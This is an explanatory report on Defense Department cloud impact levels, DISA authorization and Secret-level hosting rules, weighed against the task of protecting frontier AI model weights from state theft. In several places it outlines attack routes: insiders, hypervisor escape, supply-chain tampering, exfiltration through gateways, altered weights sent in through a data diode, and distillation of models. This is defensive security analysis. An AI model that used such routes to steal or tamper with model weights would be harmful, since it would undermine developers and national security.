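# Defense Department Cloud Impact Levels and the Hosting of Frontier AI Models in Classified Clouds

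## Model weights, classified clouds and what each is protected from

The US Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, stores some of its data on computers that commercial cloud companies run. It rates each cloud service by the most sensitive data the service may hold. The highest rating, Impact Level 6, covers information classified up to Secret. The intelligence agencies have separate clouds for top-secret work. Since 2024, several AI developers have installed frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time) in both Impact Level 6 and top-secret clouds.

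A model hosted in a classified cloud is itself worth stealing. Security researchers who want to keep foreign governments from copying frontier models have begun to borrow from the rules for classified systems, although the government wrote those rules for a different problem.

### What a thief gets

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and uses the result to choose the next fragment of text. To train the model, the developer starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well.

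Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. The report focuses on the weights because they are the product of all the computing power, data and improvements in method that a developer puts into a model. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids the expense of rebuilding the model and needs only its architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together, is harder for developers to keep secret than the weights themselves, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the file.

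Stealing model weights means copying them, so the developer still has the original file and may not notice the theft. Customers normally reach a closed model through an interface on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for abuse, block a user or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a stolen copy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that a stolen weight file confers "immediate, deployable capability", since the thief can run the model and also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for new purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies to deploy their models with care. The developer cannot recall the stolen copy, though newer models will eventually make it less attractive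 to use.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a company's research know-how can be worth more than any single model, because a rival can apply a better training method to every model it builds from then on. However, the rival needs chips, data and engineers to do so, while using a stolen weight file takes much less. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weight file through distillation, which involves putting huge numbers of questions to the model and training another model on the answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of this in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), citing millions of exchanges with American models. Securing the weights does little against distillation, since it uses only the answers the model gives to users.

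The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that governments have not stolen weights, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

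### What a state can do that a criminal cannot

RAND classifies attackers by their people, time, money and access. Its class for serious crime covers roughly ten experienced professionals who work for several months with a budget of up to $1 million and no initial access to the target. The same class includes the lone insider, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who has far less skill and money but already has access. A routine operation by a leading intelligence service involves a hundred people, a year and $10 million, and the top cyber powers can each carry out more than a hundred of these a year. The highest class covers the few operations that matter most to the most capable states, for which RAND assumes a thousand people with expertise years ahead of anything public, several years of work and up to $1 billion.

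A state has advantages besides money. It can intercept communications at the network level, and its agents have legal cover at home. It can also run slow operations, such as having someone apply for a job at the target company and stay there for years, or tampering with equipment before the company buys it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that compromising hardware in the supply chain takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-standing presence, which puts it largely out of reach of amateurs and lone hackers. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to get at weights also includes extortion, reading signals that leak from running equipment, digital access to networks with no outside connection, armed break-in and military takeover. Criminals can use some of the 38 too, such as bribery, but RAND estimates that eight are probably infeasible for every attacker below the level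 of a state.

One more break-in costs a state little if it already has a stock of unknown software flaws and the staff to use them. The common practice of judging a system's security by the cost of a break-in, such as the price of an unknown flaw in a popular browser, can therefore overstate its protection against such a state.

These are expert judgments. The 32 people RAND interviewed agreed much more about criminals than about states, and they disagreed especially widely about leaked signals and bulk access to unknown software flaws. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and concluded that the AI labs face threats from states that no company can handle alone. The paper discloses that some of its co-authors work for a firm that sells security testing to those labs. The participants'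 top-ranked priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, which no vendor can sell.

### How the United States classifies information

Governments have faced this kind of attacker for a long time, and classification is the system they built around their own secrets. In the United States the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a disclosure:

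- Confidential, if disclosure would damage national security.
- Secret, if the damage would be serious.
- Top Secret, if the damage would be exceptionally grave.

An official with the authority to classify must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the right level, the lower one applies.

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified material with further restrictions on who may see it, not a fourth level above Top Secret. The glossary entry *sensitive compartmented information (SCI)* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as classified information about or derived from intelligence sources, methods or analysis, which agencies must handle within formal access control systems set up by the Director of National Intelligence. According to the Department of Commerce's *Access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI)*, access requires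 a Top Secret clearance, a need to know the particular material, and separate approval.

Under the executive order, officials may classify information only if the US government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it. Model weights that a company trained with its own money to sell to its own customers do not clearly meet this condition, however much damage their theft might do.

### What a cloud provider rents out

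A cloud provider rents out computing that the customer would otherwise buy and run. Cloud services come in three forms, which differ in how much the provider manages. With infrastructure as a service, the customer gets bare computing capacity and installs everything else. With platform as a service, the provider also supplies the operating system, and the customer brings its own applications. With software as a service, the provider supplies a finished application that the customer only configures and uses.

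Each form moves the line between what the provider must secure and what the customer must secure. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes the Defense Department's cloud security rules, draws that line in DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). The customer in this setting is the mission owner, the defense office that runs a system on the cloud service. In outline the division looks like this:

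| What needs securing | Office's own data center | Infrastructure | Platform | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical hardware | Mission owner | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Mission owner | Mission owner | Provider | Provider |
| Application | Mission owner | Mission owner | Mostly mission owner | Provider |
| Non-public defense data | Defense Department | Defense Department | Defense Department | Defense Department |

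The mission owner and the provider have to share the duties because neither can do them all. The mission owner cannot inspect every server in the provider's building, and the provider does not know which of the mission owner's staff should see which file. Because each side might assume the other has handled a task, DISA requires a written service agreement that assigns the duties. DISA also warns that the split can vary between offerings, even from the same provider.

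As the bottom row of the table shows, the department stays responsible for protecting data it cannot release to the public, whatever cloud service it rents. Model weights are harder to place in this scheme because they are both part of an application and a data file that someone might steal. They also belong to the AI developer, which may be neither the cloud provider nor the mission owner.

### Two assets in one machine

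When a model processes a classified document, the same machine holds both a government secret and one of a company's most valuable files, the model's weights. Suppose an analyst gives a model a twelve-page Secret document and asks which of the units it mentions are short of fuel. The text travels over a classified network to a data center, where a server loads it into the memory of a group of AI chips. The weights are already in that memory, and both stay there for the few seconds the chips need to compute an answer from them.

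The government wrote its rules for classified hosting to keep classified documents from leaking. The rules govern who may read a document, which networks may carry it and where copies may end up. Weight security has to protect model weights, which belong to a company that needs to keep training them, updating them and serving them to customers.

Model weights are in one respect easier to guard than a twelve-page document, which can be photographed or memorized. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and a single terabyte takes about 22 hours to cross a 100-megabit connection, which gives a defender a chance to notice the transfer. RAND also points out that most people who use a model never need to read its weights. A developer can put the file behind an interface that returns only answers.

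The location of the copies is a bigger difficulty. The Secret document can stay inside classified systems for as long as it exists. The weights came from the developer's own data centers, where the developer may well keep a copy and serve the same model or a close relative of it to the public over the internet. A spy who wants the weights can target whichever copy has the worst protection, so even a flawless classified site can't keep them safe if a copy elsewhere is poorly protected. RAND noted in 2024 that the need to keep commercial models available online severely limits how far a company can isolate them.

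Who should be trusted also differs for each file. A clearance means the government has judged that someone may handle its secrets. The clearance does not establish whether that person, perhaps an administrator at the cloud provider, should be able to copy a developer's weights. Many of the people who need to work on the weights are the developer's own researchers, who may hold no clearance.

Still, people who design protection for weights keep drawing on government security standards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand top-priority state operations. The requirements build on the same federal catalogue of security controls as the impact levels, and take much of their building standard from the rules for intelligence facilities. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference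 Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built site that would protect both the weights and the users' data, but would require limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 pressed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Agencies are to offer willing companies help such as vetting staff and securing data centers, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

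The rules for classified clouds are an attractive template for protecting model weights. They already exist, they were written with foreign intelligence services in mind, and cloud companies have shown that they can run commercial technology under them. The question is whether a developer that applied the same rules to its own weights, while still training the model and selling access to it, could keep a determined state from stealing a copy.

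## How the Pentagon rates and authorizes cloud services

Two officials have to approve before a defense office can run a system with sensitive data in a commercial cloud. An official at DISA decides whether the cloud service is secure enough for data of that sensitivity. An official in the office's own part of the department then decides whether to accept the risk of running that system there. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)*, dated January 30, 2025, sets out the procedure.

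DISA's June 30, 2026 update to the rulebook mostly changes the rules on staff and facilities, according to *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a blog post by InfusionPoints, a company that prepares cloud providers for these assessments.

### Rating the data

Take the analyst who wants a model to find the units short of fuel in a Secret document. The analyst's office is the mission owner, and its first job is to rate its system on three qualities:

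- Confidentiality: only the right people can read the information.
- Integrity: nobody can alter it without permission.
- Availability: it is there when someone needs it.

The office rates each quality low, moderate or high, depending on whether a failure would do limited, serious or severe harm. A leak of the fuel document could show an enemy which units cannot move. A false figure could send fuel to the wrong place, and an outage could leave planners without the document. The department's instruction on managing risk governs the rating, as does CNSSI 1253, which is used to select security controls for national security systems. The government uses these systems for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information.

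The office then picks the impact level that best fits the rating and the type of information. DISA assumes moderate confidentiality and integrity at Impact Levels 2 and 4, and high at Levels 5 and 6. It does not set a level for availability, so the mission owner has to check what the provider offers and write any further needs into the contract.

A Secret document requires Impact Level 6, the only level that accepts classified information. Choosing between Impact Levels 4 and 5 takes more judgment. DISA uses the same phrase, "serious adverse effect", for the harm from a leak at Impact Levels 4, 5 and 6, so in practice the levels differ by the type of information they hold. An official may also choose Impact Level 5 for data that qualifies for Impact Level 4 but seems to need more protection.

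The rating does not depend on the value of the software that processes the data. An office that used a frontier model only to summarize published documents could use an Impact Level 2 service, even though the model's weights would be worth as much to a thief there as at Impact Level 6.

### The four levels

The table gives the levels as DISA defined them in January 2025.

| Level | Data | Who may share the cloud | Network connection | Minimum control baseline |
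|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Level 2 | Public information and unclassified data of low sensitivity | Anyone, including companies and the public | Internet | FedRAMP Moderate |
| Impact Level 4 | Controlled unclassified information and other non-public mission data | Federal, state, local and tribal government, and companies that support them; in some cases other companies | NIPRNet, through an approved boundary, for most defense offices; private or internet links for other customers | FedRAMP Moderate, plus CNSSI 1253 controls for moderate confidentiality and integrity |
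| Impact Level 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors that run systems for them | As at Impact Level 4 | FedRAMP High, plus CNSSI 1253 controls for high confidentiality and integrity; national security systems need a further set |
| Impact Level 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal agencies and contractors that run Secret systems for the department | SIPRNet or other approved private circuits | FedRAMP High, plus CNSSI 1253 controls for high confidentiality and integrity, the further set for national security systems, and the Classified Overlay |

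Controlled unclassified information is material that is not classified but that agencies must or may safeguard under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. NIPRNet is the department's unclassified network, and SIPRNet is its network for information up to Secret. FedRAMP is the government's general program for assessing cloud services.

The impact levels differ widely in how strictly they separate customers. At Impact Level 4, a defense office may share a physical server with other customers. The provider must therefore show that its software stops one customer from reaching another's data or virtual machines, and that its monitoring would detect an attempt. It must also be able to give investigators another customer's data without releasing the department's.

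The January 2025 text is inconsistent about Impact Level 5. One passage allows providers to separate customers by software alone at Impact Levels 2, 4 and 5, but another requires physical separation at Impact Level 5 from any customer outside the federal government. DISA said it was reviewing these rules with the National Security Agency (NSA). Impact Level 6 requires separate infrastructure used only for government work, in buildings approved for classified processing, with its own rules for networks and staff. It is the highest level, and DISA refers offices with more sensitive work to clouds offered by the intelligence agencies.

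The impact levels skip 1 and 3 because they are based on an older scheme, the Cloud Security Model, which had six levels. DISA merged Level 1, for public information, into Level 2, and Level 3, for the less sensitive controlled information, into Level 4. It kept the other numbers so they would still match the older documents.

### Turning a level into a list of controls

A control is a single security requirement. Most come from NIST SP 800-53, the federal catalogue, and many have blanks to fill in. The control on penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system, leaves blank how often to test and which systems to test. A baseline is a selection of controls, often with many of the blanks filled in. FedRAMP can also add detail to a control. For example, the catalogue requires more than one proof of identity to log in to an administrator's account, and FedRAMP's *Rev5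 Control Guidance* adds that the method must resist phishing.

DISA builds its baselines in layers, starting with FedRAMP's Moderate or High baseline. It then adds a layer called FedRAMP+, which contains more controls and fills in some of the values that the controls leave blank. FedRAMP+ exists mainly because the department, unlike the rest of the federal government, has to categorize all its systems under CNSSI 1253. The last layer is made up of overlays, each a package of extra controls for one kind of data, such as personal records or classified information. The mission owner has to meet some of these extra controls itself.

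One of the controls requires that, at every impact level, a mission system be able to encrypt the department's stored data with keys that only the department controls. The office can keep the keys on the department's own network, rent a key-storage device in the provider's cloud that only the office manages, or use an NSA-approved key service from the provider. A technician who copied the disk would get only scrambled data. The office can also make the data unreadable by destroying the key, without the provider's help.

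DISA says only that encryption makes it harder for a hacker or a disloyal employee of the provider to read the data. The rule applies only to the department's data, so it does not by itself give an AI developer the same control over its weights.

### Testing the service

To apply for Impact Level 4, 5 or 6, a provider needs a sponsor in the Defense Department, usually an office that wants to use the service. The provider then normally hires an accredited outside firm to test the controls and write a report. DISA analysts review the report, along with confidential documents from the provider, and assess the overall risk.

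DISA reuses earlier work where it can. One assessor can test for FedRAMP and the department at the same time, and a service approved at one impact level is automatically approved at the lower ones. However, DISA and the mission owner have to review another agency's approval carefully, because that agency may have accepted risks that the department should not. If nobody has authorized the service before, a defense organization can arrange and pay for a full assessment, provided it has a confirmed need that only this service can meet.

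Any service with a FedRAMP Moderate or High authorization automatically qualifies for Impact Level 2, and DISA issues a written decision only to withdraw that status. Impact Level 6 follows the same process as Impact Levels 4 and 5 but also requires clearances for buildings and staff. If the cloud is in a contractor's building, DISA validates the assessor's report jointly with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which clears contractor facilities. The provider needs a classified contract before it can get a facility clearance.

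### The two approvals

If the risk looks tolerable, DISA's authorizing official signs a provisional authorization. DISA calls this an "acknowledgement of risk". It is only a partial acceptance because DISA does not know how each office will use the service.

*239.7602-1 General*, part of the Defense Department's procurement regulation (DFARS), generally allows the department to award cloud contracts only to providers with a provisional authorization at the right level. The department's chief information officer can waive this requirement. A provider of a private cloud on government premises can also win a contract before it has the authorization, as long as it gets the authorization before the cloud goes into use.

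The mission owner picks a service from DISA's catalogue and brings the plan to its authorizing official. That official must use DISA's evidence for the provider's share of the controls, and then has the rest of the system assessed. For a finished application, the rest is mostly user accounts and the mission owner's rules for using the service. The official can ask for extra safeguards where a risk seems too high, and the mission owner must write these into its contract with the provider.

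DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025) lists 17 rules for the office's share of the work. Many are routine, such as giving administrators no more access than they need, collecting logs in one place and deleting unused virtual machines. At Impact Level 6, the office must also get approval to connect to SIPRNet, through the same process as any other system on that network.

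If satisfied, the official grants an authority to operate. Every mission system needs one, even at Impact Level 2, although some finished applications have a department-wide authorization that other offices can reuse. In our example, DISA's signature allows the cloud service to hold Secret documents, and the official's allows this office to put its fuel documents there, in this system, with these users.

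People often treat the two decisions as one. In *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP says that far too many people, inside and outside government, took a FedRAMP authorization to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk. The program now uses the word "certification" instead of "authorization", partly to end that confusion.

### One offering at a time

DISA authorizes individual cloud services rather than companies, so a company with an approved storage service cannot use that approval to sell the department a new AI service. An application that runs on another company's approved cloud still needs its own authorization because it has to meet many of the same controls as the cloud, though it can inherit some of them.

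If the department pays the provider of an approved commercial cloud to build an exact copy on a military base, assessors must review the copy too. The first cloud's authorization helps them but does not carry over, because the hardware and location are new. Data centers do not receive separate authorizations; assessors examine each one as part of the service it houses.

A change in a cloud provider's ownership can also put its authorization in doubt. The provider must notify the department of a possible sale six months ahead, which gives DISA time to review the risk and mission owners time to move their data.

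An AI company that announces it "has Impact Level 6" has therefore not said which service holds the authorization. That service may be the company's own product or a cloud provider's service that includes the company's model.

### Keeping the authorization

After DISA grants the authorization, the provider must scan for vulnerabilities every month and undergo a new assessment every year. For services in FedRAMP's catalogue, DISA relies on FedRAMP's monitoring as far as it can and collects separate reports only on the department's additional controls. Clouds that serve only the Defense Department cannot enter that catalogue, so their providers report directly to DISA, which passes the results to every mission owner using the service.

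The provider must also give 30 days' notice of any significant change, meaning one likely to affect the system's security. DISA tells the affected mission owners and reviews the plan. After the change, an outside assessor tests the service again. DISA can revoke the authorization if a provider makes an unapproved change that affects risk.

A provider can also lose its authorization if it loses its FedRAMP status or neglects its security duties. A service that runs on top of another may lose its authorization when the underlying service does. A provider that cannot or will not fix the problem may then be in breach of contract.

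DISA calls revocation "an extreme measure" and promises to work with the provider first. If it withdrew approval from a cloud, every office that relies on that cloud would have to find somewhere else to run its systems, so revocation is harder to carry out against a larger provider.

### How the rules have changed

DISA published the first edition of the guide, *Department of Defense (DoD) Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2015), in January 2015. It replaced the Cloud Security Model and covered work up to Secret, according to Defense Daily's *DISA Released New Cloud Security Requirements Guide*. DISA revised the guide several times, then replaced it in June 2024 with two guides, one for providers and one for mission owners. The assessment firm Schellman (2024) told providers they would have to learn both.

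The January 2025 release gave existing services at Impact Levels 5 and 6 until the end of that year to meet the fifth revision of the NIST catalogue. The provider guide then went from its second release to its seventh in 17 months. DISA intends the guide to change quickly. Its *DoD Cloud Computing Security* describes the approach as "Agile Policy Development" and invites comments at any time.

InfusionPoints writes that the seventh release "looks like a maintenance release". The release removes the expired 2025 deadlines, adopts the name Department of War, revises the rules on facilities and requires background investigations for more provider staff. InfusionPoints mentions no change to the impact levels, the control baselines, the two approvals or the 30-day notice, but its post focuses on staffing and is not a full comparison. InfusionPoints advises providers to check the new text against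 the version their current authorization is based on.

Larger changes have come from FedRAMP, whose requirements form the bottom layer of every baseline. Its Consolidated Rules for 2026 took effect in July 2026 and become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*. They replace the Low, Moderate and High labels with Classes A to D. Class C corresponds to Moderate and Class D to High, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures*. The department's baselines, at least in the January 2025 text, still use the old names.

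FedRAMP is also replacing its Rev5 certification with a new one, 20x, which relies more on measurable and automated evidence. It will accept no new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027, though existing certifications will stay valid until at least the end of 2028. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x would open to Classes A, B and C by the end of August 2026, while Class D still awaited a pilot. 20x therefore did not yet cover the High baseline, on which Impact Levels 5 and 6 build.

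Some of the new rules are stricter. Providers must file quarterly reports, and the deadline for reporting some security incidents drops to as little as 15 minutes, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Other rules give providers more freedom, since FedRAMP has removed most of the values it used to set for the blanks in controls and expects providers to choose their own.

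FedRAMP has also abolished the plan of action and milestones, a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them, and replaced it with a list of accepted weaknesses. FedRAMP says providers mostly used the plans to live with weaknesses for a long time anyway. The Defense Department has not abolished these plans, and InfusionPoints tells providers to use them to track staff who do not yet meet the new rules. A provider that serves both civilian agencies and the department may therefore have to record the same weakness in two ways.

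The process for granting an authority to operate is changing too. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reported that the department had announced a replacement for its Risk Management Framework, called the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which puts more weight on automation and continuous monitoring. In July 2026, the online policy library of the department's chief information officer still listed the instruction for the old framework.

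### What passing an assessment establishes

A provisional authorization is good evidence that a provider had a known set of controls in place at the time of the assessment and that DISA judged the remaining risk tolerable. It does not establish that the service would withstand any particular attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service.

The impact level reflects the sensitivity of the data and the harm from losing it. DISA also sorts weaknesses into three categories by the effect of exploiting them. Exploiting a weakness in the most severe category leads directly and immediately to a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the middle category it could lead to such a loss, and in the least severe the weakness only degrades other protections. Neither rating depends on who the attacker is, so a flaw that an amateur could exploit may fall into the same category as one that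 only a few governments could exploit.

The assessment includes some real attacks, since penetration testing is one of the controls. But the catalogue's wording of that control has no field for specifying how capable an attacker the testers should imitate. A short test with public tools and a long one that imitates a foreign intelligence service could both satisfy the control.

The depth of the evidence also varies. An NSA evaluation of a provider's key service takes at least three months. The NSA prefers to test the platform directly but accepts the provider's own statement where direct testing is not feasible. DISA does not guarantee that a system with every specified setting will be completely secure.

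The controls still offer some protection against a state. Encryption, tight limits on access and prompt repair of flaws hinder every attacker, and the separate infrastructure at Impact Level 6 closes off routes that an attacker could use against an ordinary commercial cloud. But an Impact Level 6 authorization does not translate directly into any of RAND's security levels, because RAND defines its levels by the attacker a developer should be able to stop, while the Defense Department defines its impact levels by the data a service may hold. Working out how much protection an authorized service would give a set of weights requires examining which attacks each safeguard would stop.

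## What Secret-level hosting demands of buildings, networks and staff

The analyst's fuel document travels from a terminal over a network to a server that hosts the model in a Secret cloud. The server is in a protected room, and the provider's staff keep it running. An attacker could target any of these, and Impact Level 6 has rules for all of them, which DISA's January 2025 guide details.

### Machines that serve only the government

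A commercial cloud provider keeps its prices down by running many customers' workloads on the same server. Software called a hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, and keeps customers out of one another's memory. An attacker who knows of a flaw in the hypervisor can rent a virtual machine, break out of it and read the data other customers are processing.

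DISA lists other dangers of sharing infrastructure with other customers. The provider's management systems can open a back door into customers' data, and police who seize one customer's files may take a disk that also holds the department's files.

At Impact Level 6, the provider must dedicate the whole infrastructure to government work, including its servers, its storage, the network that connects them and the systems that manage them. The rule has to cover the management systems because anyone who controls them can usually copy or reconfigure the virtual machines, however well the servers themselves are separated.

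An attacker therefore can't gain access by renting server space. But government tenants may still share servers, and DISA accepts separation by software between them. Someone who had already taken over one agency's Secret system could use a hypervisor flaw to reach another agency's system or the weights of a model running on the same machine.

DISA expects the Secret cloud to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial cloud, which spares the provider from designing a second one. The similarity also helps attackers, who can rent the commercial version, search it for flaws and expect many of them to be in the Secret copy too, though they would still need a way to reach that copy.

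One way to compromise a cloud is to tamper with equipment before the provider buys it. At Impact Levels 4, 5 and 6, the provider must submit a plan for keeping counterfeit or malicious parts and software out of its cloud, and DISA must approve it. This requirement mainly checks the provider's purchasing process, so a state that altered a chip at the factory might well get it past a provider that followed its plan exactly.

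### On-premises, off-premises and "virtually on-premises"

A cloud is on-premises if its equipment stands on property that the Defense Department owns or controls, even if the provider owns the equipment. DISA's example is a shipping container full of a commercial provider's servers, parked next to a military data center and connected to its network. Commercial space also qualifies if the department leases it and runs its security. A cloud in the provider's own data center is off-premises.

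"Virtually on-premises" is a category in between. The equipment stands in a commercial building, but the department treats it as if it were inside a base's fence. To qualify, the provider has to meet several conditions:

- The equipment serves only the department and stands in its own cage or room, or at the very least in locked cabinets with sides that nobody can remove.
- An automated entry system checks a token or a biometric, such as a fingerprint, and logs everyone who comes and goes.
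- The building's owner watches the space from outside with cameras and an intrusion alarm. DISA strongly recommends that the department also run its own cameras and motion sensors inside.
- The department's network extends to the equipment, and the provider manages the equipment from a network area that it uses for nothing else.

The arrangement ends if there is even one connection to the management network of the provider's other clouds. DISA wrote these conditions mostly for Impact Levels 4 and 5. It applies the same idea to Secret clouds because it treats each one as an extension of SIPRNet, wherever the building is. A Secret cloud must also meet the rules for classified facilities.

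A locked cage keeps out the building's other customers and their technicians. It protects less well than a military base against a burglar helped by the building's staff, so the log and the cameras matter as much as the lock.

The department also requires its data to stay under exclusive US legal jurisdiction, which limits where the building can be. Data held off the department's premises must be in the 50 states, the District of Columbia or outlying US areas, unless an authorizing official allows an exception. A US base abroad may also meet the jurisdiction requirement, depending on the agreement with the host country. The provider must give the customer a list of every place the data could be stored. These rules prevent a foreign government from using its courts or police to seize the servers, but they don't protect against attacks over a network.

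### How a request reaches the cloud

At Impact Levels 4 and 5, a commercial cloud that serves the department usually has an internet connection for its other customers and a private line to NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network. An attacker might try to get into the cloud from the internet and then use the private line to enter NIPRNet. The department therefore places a cloud access point, a set of firewalls and intrusion detectors, on the line. It lets the cloud answer requests from NIPRNet but blocks traffic that the cloud starts, apart from approved exceptions. The provider must also show that its network has no path from the internet to NIPRNet.

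A cloud access point protects the department's network from the cloud. DISA states that it does not protect the application in the cloud, which the mission owner or the provider has to defend separately. The weights of a model described as sitting "behind" an access point therefore still need their own protection.

A Secret cloud has no direct connection to the internet. It is a closed part of SIPRNet and uses SIPRNet addresses. DISA long ago stopped requiring Secret clouds to have a boundary access point, which sits between the department and an outside cloud (*CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*). The January 2025 guide requires an internal access point instead, so the analyst's request goes from a SIPRNet terminal through that access point to the server.

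SIPRNet is not quite air-gapped, though people often describe such systems that way. An air-gapped system has no network connection of any kind to outside networks. When the department extends SIPRNet to a commercial data center, the traffic may run over a telephone company's lines, protected by encryption that the NSA has approved for national security systems. Some users, such as executives with travel kits, connect to SIPRNet across the internet, using the same encryption and approved gateways.

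Someone who tapped the cable would get only encrypted data, and someone on the internet could not reach the model's login page. This protection depends on the gateways and encryption devices working properly. It also depends on the other users of SIPRNet, who include defense offices, other federal agencies and contractors with Secret systems. An attacker who controlled one of their terminals would be on SIPRNet but would still need a login to the model.

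To steal the weights, an intruder would still have to move the file out through a gateway, where its size could reveal the theft, or get someone to carry out a disk.

### A separate network for administrators

Cloud administrators start and stop machines, install updates and change settings. Engineers call the path that carries these commands the management plane, and the path that carries analysts' questions the user plane. An attacker may get one office's data through the user plane but every customer's through the management plane.

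For shared clouds at Impact Levels 4 and 5, DISA concedes that it "cannot dictate" how the provider designs its management plane. It recommends keeping the two planes apart and considers that separation when it assesses risk. DISA assumes that the management plane may connect to the provider's corporate network, the internet, and the provider's sites around the world. A foreign intelligence service could trick an employee into opening a malicious email, then try to reach the management plane from the employee's laptop.

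Impact Level 6 does not allow this route. The provider must build a dedicated Secret management plane. If its administrators work at a different site from the servers, they connect through SIPRNet or an approved encrypted tunnel. The mission owner's administrators also work over SIPRNet, and they encrypt their traffic a second time so that others on the network who hold clearances but have no need to know cannot read it. At every impact level, the cloud must record all management activity.

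Recording administrators' commands helps investigators after a theft but does not stop an administrator from copying a file. The closed network slows maintenance because an engineer at the provider's headquarters can't log in and fix a fault. Someone has to bring each repair and update into the Secret cloud from outside, and an attacker can tamper with it before it gets there.

### Moving data between classification levels

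An AI developer trains its model on its own unclassified systems, so the weights have to enter the Secret cloud from a lower level. Some of the model's answers may later need to go the other way, for example if an unclassified office needs the fuel figures. Under DISA's guide, an authorizing official must approve any transfer from a higher impact level to a lower one, someone must monitor the connection for unauthorized traffic, and classified systems may need a cross-domain solution.

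A cross-domain solution is a controlled link between networks of different classification. One kind, a guard, opens each file and checks it against rules, such as allowed formats and prohibited classification markings. It then passes the file on, rejects it or holds it for a person to review. Another kind, a data diode, physically limits traffic to one direction. It might have a light source at one end of a fiber and a sensor at the other, with nothing that could send a signal back.

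A diode that points into the Secret cloud suits model weights well because the developer can send in a new version and nobody can use the same link to take the old one out. But the diode would also let in weights or supporting software that a spy had altered at the developer's office. The altered version could not send data out through the diode, but it could still give false answers, or send data out if another route became available.

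Links out of the Secret cloud are riskier because they have to let some data leave. A guard could easily be set to reject a file the size of a model. A few secret figures in an ordinary-looking table are much harder to detect, so an outbound guard probably protects the weights better than it protects the documents.

### Rooms approved for open storage

DISA mostly relies on the physical security controls in the FedRAMP baselines for buildings at Impact Levels 2, 4 and 5, with some additions at Levels 4 and 5. Impact Level 6 requires more. On the department's premises, servers must be in a "secure room" that officials have approved for open storage at the highest classification of the data inside.

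Open storage means that classified material can be left unattended outside a safe. Racks of running servers can't be locked in a safe overnight like a Secret document, so the room itself has to protect them. The construction standard for these rooms is in the department's manual on protecting classified information. Top-secret clouds go into rooms built to the intelligence agencies' own standard.

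A secure room helps stop people without permission to enter from walking out with a disk or plugging a device into a server, but it does not stop someone who is allowed to be there. DISA's section on facilities also adds no rule of its own about signals that leak from running equipment, which RAND lists as one way to steal model weights. Any protection against such leaks would have to come from the manual or the control baselines.

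A thief could get data from a discarded disk without a break-in, so the rules also cover disposal. At Impact Levels 4 and 5, the provider may reuse a disk elsewhere after purging it by NIST's method, but must destroy it if there is any doubt that the purge worked. At Impact Level 6, an on-premises provider may never reuse a disk at a lower classification and must follow the NSA's stricter manual for making the data irretrievable. These rules also protect a developer's model weights if they were stored on a disk with Secret files, even if the developer didn't ask for that protection.

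### Tokens and encryption keys

Passwords are easy to steal, so the department wants people to log in with a physical token as well. The token holds a secret key that does not leave it. To check a user, the system sends new data for the token to sign with the key, then verifies the signature and checks that the token hasn't been canceled. A spy who tricks a user into typing a PIN on a fake page still needs the token to log in.

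The rules get stricter with each step up:

| Level | Department's users | Provider's administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Impact Level 2 | Department's smart card for administrators | More than one proof of identity; hardware token preferred |
| Impact Level 4 | Department's smart card for everyone | As at Impact Level 2 |
| Impact Level 5 | Department's smart card for everyone | Hardware token, with a login system used only for the dedicated infrastructure |
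| Impact Level 6 | SIPRNet token for everyone | SIPRNet token |

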